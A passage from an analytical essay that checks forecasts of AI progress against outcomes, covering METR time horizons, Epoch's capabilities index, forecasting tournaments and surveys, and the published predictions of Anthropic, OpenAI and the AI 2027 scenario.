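or about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. The forecast was almost four times too low, and the growth between these two models corresponds to a doubling every 97 days.

Random error can't easily explain such a gap. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% range of 6 to 98 hours, so even the bottom of the range was well above the forecast. METR had warned in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster who therefore assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted about 7 hours, which is closer but still too low. In January 2026, after extending its set of tasks, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

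Kokotajlo did better here by predicting, when METR published its graph, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, he wrote that new models were already above METR's trend. His team had mostly finished the scenario before the graph came out, so they hadn't fitted their view to it, but they had also given some weight to steady exponential growth. The data since then don't prove him right about the shape of the curve, because a single change to a faster but steady rate would also put the new models above METR's original trend.

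#### A correction and a ceiling

In March 2026, METR corrected a problem in its statistical analysis, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The correction matters little for the forecast, because at a doubling time of 97 days, a 20% fall equals about a month of progress.

A more serious problem is that METR has run short of difficult tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. If a model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how steeply the curve is assumed to fall.

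A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)ᵇ, where h is the time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. A model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, so its odds are 9 to 1. If b is 2, the time horizon is 8 × √9 = 24 hours. If b is 1, it is 8 × 9 = 72 hours. The results on eight-hour tasks are the same in both cases, and only tasks longer than a day could show which answer is right.

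METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For one recent model, the estimates are 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the assumptions. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about two and a half years of progress on METR's original trend. A forecast of 30 hours for this model might be almost three times too high or nine times too low, and METR's tests could not show which.

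### How long a trend break takes to find

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this trouble because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. But Epoch identified an acceleration in the index only about 20 months after the acceleration began. Epoch dates the change to April 2024, launched the index in October 2025, and analysed the acceleration using data up to December 2025. Nine months before Epoch's finding, METR had given a more tentative warning about 2024, based on a different kind of test.

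Growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025. Epoch roughly equates 5 points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the gap is a little over two doublings, or a time horizon about five times as long as the forecast implied.

Part of the delay was that the index didn't exist yet, but even with the index, nobody could have confirmed the break quickly. If six leading models come out each year at regular intervals, and each score differs from the trend by a random 3 points or so, a growth rate fitted to one year of scores has a standard error of about 4.3 points a year. The increase from 8 to 15 is 7 points a year, less than twice the standard error, so chance remains a plausible explanation. After 18 months, the standard error falls to about 2.3, and the increase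 is three times as large. An analyst who doesn't know when the break happened needs even stronger evidence, because trying many possible dates makes it easier to find a break by chance.

The date of the acceleration is uncertain too. The fitted date, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the faster pace. Either the acceleration began for another reason or the fitted date is a few months early.

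### Kinds of error

Most of these errors fall into four groups, which differ in who could have noticed them first.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the forecast | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | Too high | Anyone who works out the cost |
| New training method | GPT-5's training compute | Too high for compute | The lab that uses the method |
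| Saturated measure | Time horizons above 16 hours | Direction unknown | Anyone with harder tests |
| Late detection | The faster growth of capability since 2024 | Too low | Labs, if they test unreleased models |

The 9.9-month trend failed because later models followed the other growth rate that Sevilla's team had measured, which the team trusted less. Cotra made a similar mistake in setting a low figure for algorithmic progress, but at a time when there was little data to choose from. More careful judgment might have helped in both cases, and it didn't require secret information.

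Inside knowledge would have helped most with new training methods. But to forecast the field's largest training run, OpenAI's staff would also have needed to know whether xAI was moving effort into reinforcement learning.

One change can also cause several errors. Reinforcement learning lowered the training compute of OpenAI's flagship model, probably helped speed up the growth in capability, and so brought METR's tests to their ceiling sooner. A forecaster who extended the old trends in 2024 would have overestimated OpenAI's compute and underestimated the field's capability. Outsiders could see both errors by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch had enough data to report the break in its index four months later.

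## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI progress

Epoch AI and METR mostly publish measured trends and leave readers to make their own forecasts. In a tournament or survey, each participant commits to a number before anyone knows the outcome, so the organisers can score it later. Several tournaments and surveys have covered AI since 2019. Their participants have mostly been generalist forecasters, academics and people interested in AI safety, so the results are better evidence about those groups than about the labs, Epoch AI or METR.

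### Early contests

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. An analyst at Open Philanthropy checked where each true value fell in the range of outcomes Metaculus had forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the range.

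Across all the questions, the forecasts passed this test, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing performance and the number of papers researchers would publish. The analyst doubted that the overestimates showed much about AI. Some of the questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers published over about six months, when conference dates can affect the count more than growth does.

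The forecasts were also not very good. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where treating every possible value as equally likely scores 0, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions with numerical answers. A smaller set of AI questions, which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered together, averaged 1.77. Expertise may have helped, but this set had only 11 resolved questions with numerical answers, and they may have been easier.

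Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran another contest from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched the outcomes most closely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

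The contest suggests that a good record on geopolitical questions is a poor guide to accuracy on AI benchmarks. The superforecasters can't have done badly only because they are generalists, since many Metaculus users are generalists too.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of superforecasters against experts began as a study of threats to humanity. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

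The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports AI results that surprised both groups. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

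| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. However, all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so each group's errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

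Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the reason is that experts wrongly expected faster progress in climate technology as well. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

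The AI experts may therefore have done better because they understood AI, or because experts tend to be optimistic about their own field and in AI the optimistic forecasts happened to be right. The climate results make the second explanation hard to dismiss, although different experts made the forecasts in each field.

The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. AI benchmark scores don't change slowly, so although the result seems to favour Epoch's method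 over human judgment, it may not carry over to them.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It asked 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's analysis, published with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

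Participants could also give an 80% range, meaning one they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how often these ranges contained it.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Actual | 80% ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
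| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. These errors offset each other, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right. OpenAI's staff could have made the later forecast before the announcement.

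The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks. The final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and other strong but untested models might have scored higher. Even so, the benchmark forecasts were good, and participants judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Readers of the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini did worse at this. Carlini (2025) explained in *AI forecasting retrospective* that he asked them for 90% ranges on 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that any answer will fall outside at least half of them, which already shows that most of those readers were overconfident.

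In AI Digest's survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. This suggests that participants did not do well simply because they expected fast progress and got it.

Some well-known AI forecasters did very well. Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier forecast had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, came third. According to her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. Peter Wildeford, who is often near the top in forecasting contests, came 14th. These two results suggest that specialising in AI forecasting helps, but Epoch singled them out after seeing the leaderboard, and other specialists may have done badly.

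The crowd in the survey also forecast FrontierMath scores much more accurately than one employee of an outside tracker. The Epoch researcher who analysed the results had written in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and in retrospect thought that even 75% had been a reasonable forecast. The researcher did worse even though Epoch runs the benchmark and their forecast came months later than most of the others. They said they had reacted too strongly to o3 and relied too much on the labels that sort FrontierMath problems by difficulty. One person's forecast is very weak evidence about Epoch as an organisation, but it shows that knowing a benchmark well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of it.

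#### Why revenue was harder than benchmarks

Participants expected the three labs' revenue to reach about half of its actual level. The starting figure they were given was out of date, because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the labs' revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains at most 40% of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many participants had expected it to double or triple.

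Epoch's researcher suggests that participants had less good data to extrapolate from when forecasting real-world effects. They had seen many benchmarks rise along an S-shaped curve, but had only a short record of AI companies' sales. Revenue is also harder to forecast because it has no upper limit, whereas a benchmark score can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Revenue depends on how many customers want the product and what they will pay, as well as on how capable the product is.

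Some questions also depended on the labs' decisions, such as whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median survey participant gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Some had assumed that OpenAI would be reluctant to report such an increase, and others had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Many also wrongly expected labs to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny. Lab staff probably have an advantage on questions like these, since they know more about what their employer is willing to publish.

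Forecasts about the wider world have erred in both directions. The survey's participants underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, and Metaculus's earlier forecasts of economic indicators were, if anything, slightly too high. Readers therefore can't correct such forecasts by assuming that AI's effects always come faster or slower than people expect.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

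The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of more prominent people, known as LEAP. It started in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, describes monthly surveys of the panel, whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

The expert panel included 76 industry respondents, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In the first three surveys, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the groups' expectations were much the same. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads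 of the leading labs were publicly predicting.

The similarity between the industry group's forecasts and those of other experts makes it less likely that people in the AI industry generally expect much faster progress. Lab staff could still differ, because they are only about a quarter of the industry group. If their forecasts were 10 points higher than everyone else's, the industry average would rise by less than 3 points. Similar forecasts also don't imply similar accuracy, which depends on how each person's answers compare with the outcomes.

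#### The first outcomes

Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, but early evidence suggests the panel has been too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

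The result is somewhat less surprising than it looks. As a reader pointed out under the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a little luck changes the score a lot. Still, the forecast was for the best score any model achieves, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was already too low before the year began.

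The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon were also conservative. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, when the best so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

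The superforecasters' forecast almost exactly matches METR's original trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year means doubling every 209 days, or about seven months. A four-month doubling time, which fits METR's more recent data better, would have given about 6.4 hours. Panellists may have given too little weight to this faster trend, which METR had already reported. But their forecasts could still prove right if no model scores much higher by December, and METR's shortage of hard tasks makes long time horizons difficult to measure.

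In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the panellist Todd (2026) compared his own and others' forecasts with what happened, and described how this kind of mistake occurs. He wrote that early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He later put more weight on the new trend, and predicted 6 hours for METR's question. On FrontierMath, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's participants had started earlier and expected 40% by the end of 2025, so the more eminent panel did worse on this benchmark than a self-selected group of mostly junior people.

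Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did somewhat better. His scoring is informal, and he chose the questions himself after arguing publicly for fast progress, so his results are best treated as a collection of examples. The pattern for superforecasters may be changing. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

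Todd's examples include the use of AI at work and AI companies' revenue. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The AI Futures Project, an outside organisation, also underestimated revenue. Its *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

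Forecasts about mathematics may have missed by even more. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions. In a separate survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have yet to validate the solution formally, but if it is correct, the researchers' median estimate was almost three decades too late.

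#### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The institute corrected one widely quoted result from LEAP's first survey. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would eventually choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

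A predicted vote share is different from a probability. Someone who is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario and be outvoted would answer 23%, even though they think the scenario has no chance of winning. Someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it might give the same answer. Readers pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected its description in November 2025. In its 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the institute avoids the ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists.

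### The missing comparison

No tournament seems to have published scores for frontier-lab staff and trend-tracking organisations on the same questions, a comparison that would test Sevilla's claim most directly. The studies above score superforecasters, academics and enthusiasts. The few results for trackers' staff are isolated cases, such as the Epoch researcher's FrontierMath forecast.

How well generalist forecasters did is weak evidence of how well Epoch or METR can track AI progress. Trend extrapolation, which succeeded in the 2022 tournament, is closer to what Epoch does, but lab staff can extrapolate trends too.

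LEAP may already be collecting the data needed to compare outside forecasters with lab staff. Its panel includes 20 respondents from large AI companies and 119 policy specialists, among whom Epoch AI is one of the best-represented organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, says it wants to identify the most accurate panellists and plans to compare the accuracy of different groups as questions resolve. So far, however, it has grouped people by profession rather than employer, which puts Epoch's staff in the same group as think-tank researchers, and lab staff in the same group as others in the industry.

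Even with the right groups, a fair test would need many questions. If one side's Brier score were better by 0.03 on average, and the difference on a single question typically varied by 0.15 around that average, it would take about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions after almost three years, and only some were about AI. Questions about AI also tend to have related answers, as the four surprises in that tournament did, so a test would need more than 200 of them.

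Individual staff members' forecasts may also be a poor proxy for their organisations' forecasts. A lab employee answering a survey may not know the lab's planning forecast or be free to use it. Epoch's staff face fewer restrictions, but their quick personal guesses aren't the same as Epoch's published trends. A proper test would ask each organisation for its own forecast and keep the answers sealed until the questions resolve.

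The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark for AI forecasting. The people who build those systems have no comparable public forecasting score.

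## The labs' own forecasts and how they turned out

Several frontier labs have published forecasts that we can check. The engineers who built GPT-4 predicted parts of its performance very accurately before they finished training it. Chief executives' much broader predictions, such as when AI will match human experts or write most software, have a worse record.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

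A training run the size of GPT-4's was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's staff trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the model's loss, which OpenAI measured on internal code that GPT-4 had not seen in training. C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Since b is negative, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the avoidable loss (the part above c). A model trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is four tenfold increases away from it. If each increase removed 15% of the avoidable loss, GPT-4's avoidable loss would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of the smaller model's.

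OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from the results of small models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the actual loss was very close to it.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. For this prediction, the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the average logarithm of their pass rates followed a similar curve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, whose pass rates are very hard to estimate because small models almost never solve them, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI chose to chart its prediction for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. Its other predictions were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted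 on the easiest problems.

Some abilities did not follow any such curve. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the result. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not predict its test score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models put on wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It picks that answer if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them gets 40%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the 30%.

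The GPT-4 predictions are still the strongest evidence that lab staff can forecast their own models. Outsiders couldn't have matched them, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, compute and training method secret, along with most details of the smaller runs. But OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and a lab has little reason to publicise the ones that failed. The method gives no dates, since loss depends on compute, not time. It also can't predict a new training method or a rival's next model.

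### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In announcing them, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the document it submitted, Anthropic said only that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", though it also stated that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. The announcement credited the forecast to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but he had suggested only that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

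Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, and work on its own for hours, days or weeks. Amodei wrote in his essay that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compared these wordings in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) and made the forecast testable. He took it to mean that AI could do almost all AI research without human help, almost all the scientific research that people at a typical company can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could do none of these. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He put the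 chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than METR's time horizon trend implied.

On those numbers, a miss would be only weak evidence against Anthropic's judgment, because it is about 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's view (94%) as on Anthropic's (50%). Powerful AI arriving in time would be stronger evidence in Anthropic's favour, since that is about 8 times as likely on Anthropic's view as on Greenblatt's.

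Earlier milestones would provide more evidence, but Anthropic had published almost none. Greenblatt therefore wrote some himself by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027. The table compares them with what Anthropic's staff later reported about their own productivity.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering task that AI usually completes | Speed-up that staff reported |
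|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | 2 times (early 2026) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | About 6 times (with Claude Mythos 5) |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months | About 12 times (October) |
| December 2026 | AI does the engineering almost alone | Practically any | None |

#### Where the milestones stand in December 2026

The staff reports are ahead of the milestones, but they are poor evidence. The first is a median for frequent users of Anthropic's models, from a thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong. The discussion there also cites a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their own work. The two later figures come from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered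 the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

METR's time horizons give some support to the March milestone. Greenblatt suggested halving them to estimate the length of the real engineering tasks a model can do inside a lab. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so the estimate is about 6 hours, most of a working day. Outsiders can't check the June milestone this way. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, which would need a time horizon of 160 hours, ten times what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

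Anthropic has probably missed the December milestone. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that it would soon do more on its own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

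Anthropic has also slowed itself down. On 30 November, Amodei postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and safety, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). The six-week delay is too short to explain a miss of many months, but it makes the forecast slightly harder to grade because Anthropic chose it.

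Greenblatt's own forecast for 2026 looks too slow. He expected AI to make Anthropic's engineers about 1.75 times as fast by December. He calculated that METR's trend would reach 3 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, but METR reported 3.1 hours in May. He expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by early 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that by July 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

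METR's estimate may even imply that engineers have passed the September milestone. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the extra pace to AI. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had written that engineers might need to become 10 times as fast to speed up AI progress by that much. However, METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3 times, and Greenblatt's conversion could be wrong. AI also helps with research, so faster engineering may not account for all of the speedup.

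Which side did better may depend on how the forecasts are scored. If powerful AI arrives in late 2027, Anthropic will have missed its date by less than a year. Yes-or-no scoring will count that as a miss and favour Greenblatt's 6%. Scoring by distance from the true date might favour Anthropic, because in 2025 Greenblatt thought powerful AI was plausible within five years but probable only within ten.

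### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made a more specific forecast in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, by March 2026.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The forecast is easiest to defend if he meant Anthropic's own. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic claimed only that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. Amodei was right that the share would rise very quickly, but he was at least several months too early. He was presumably further off for software in general. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, graded the 90% prediction "False in the relevant sense" and objected to counting lines of code at all.

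The objection is fair, because AI can write a large share of the code while making engineers only slightly more productive. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI does 90% of that coding for her. Her work then takes 64% as long as before, so she is about 1.6 times as fast. If she spends half the saved time checking the AI's code, she is only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt cites a similar case at Anthropic, where staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40% in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the company's code.

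### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's most definite public dates are goals. In October 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI used these internal goals for planning and that the dates might be "quite wrong". These goals may be the closest thing to a planning forecast that any frontier lab has published.

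On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the research priorities. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, from the news site Help Net Security, reports that people had to intervene in over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, so the agents completed fewer than half of all the tasks they attempted of that length unaided.

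Human interns need help too, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI missed its goal. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, so its success is only modest evidence of accurate forecasting. OpenAI could also work towards the result it had predicted, as a manager can after announcing an earnings figure.

### When insiders guessed too low

Lab forecasts have also been too cautious, especially about demand. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, as the French site Clubic reported in *"It surprised us"*. At that rate, revenue and usage roughly tripled over the quarter, whereas the plan implied 1.8-fold growth, so they ended it about 1.7 times as high as planned.

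The plan was also close to what an outsider would have predicted. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic knew its customers and its unreleased models, yet it planned for the same trend that outsiders could see, and growth then exceeded it. Participants in AI Digest's survey also underestimated the labs' 2025 revenue. However, a capacity plan isn't a pure forecast. Buying too many chips could ruin a company, so it may deliberately plan for less growth than it expects.

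OpenAI may have been too cautious in forecasting when AI would make scientific discoveries. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 it claimed a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. If that solution holds up, the forecast for more significant discoveries was about two years too late.

A lab researcher who used the outsiders' method did better, though his is only one forecast among many. In 2025, Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, but only at a 50% success rate.

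### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. For each measurable prediction, it compared the actual rate of change with the scenario's. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the nine months from April to December 2025 brought roughly six months of the scenario's progress.

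The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined their scores for 15 predictions, 7 of which were about compute. They averaged within each category first so that compute wouldn't dominate. The plain average of all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up its own developers. AI Futures Project staff told readers that they had written the scenario before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down, so their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Suppose they believed in April that AI made developers 10% faster, and later decided that the true figure had been zero. Measured from their April estimate, a rise to 12% by December would count as 2 points of progress instead of 12. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders confirmed that the low score mostly reflected this change of view.

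The grade also went out of date quickly. By November 2026, thezvi thought METR's findings at Anthropic put the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

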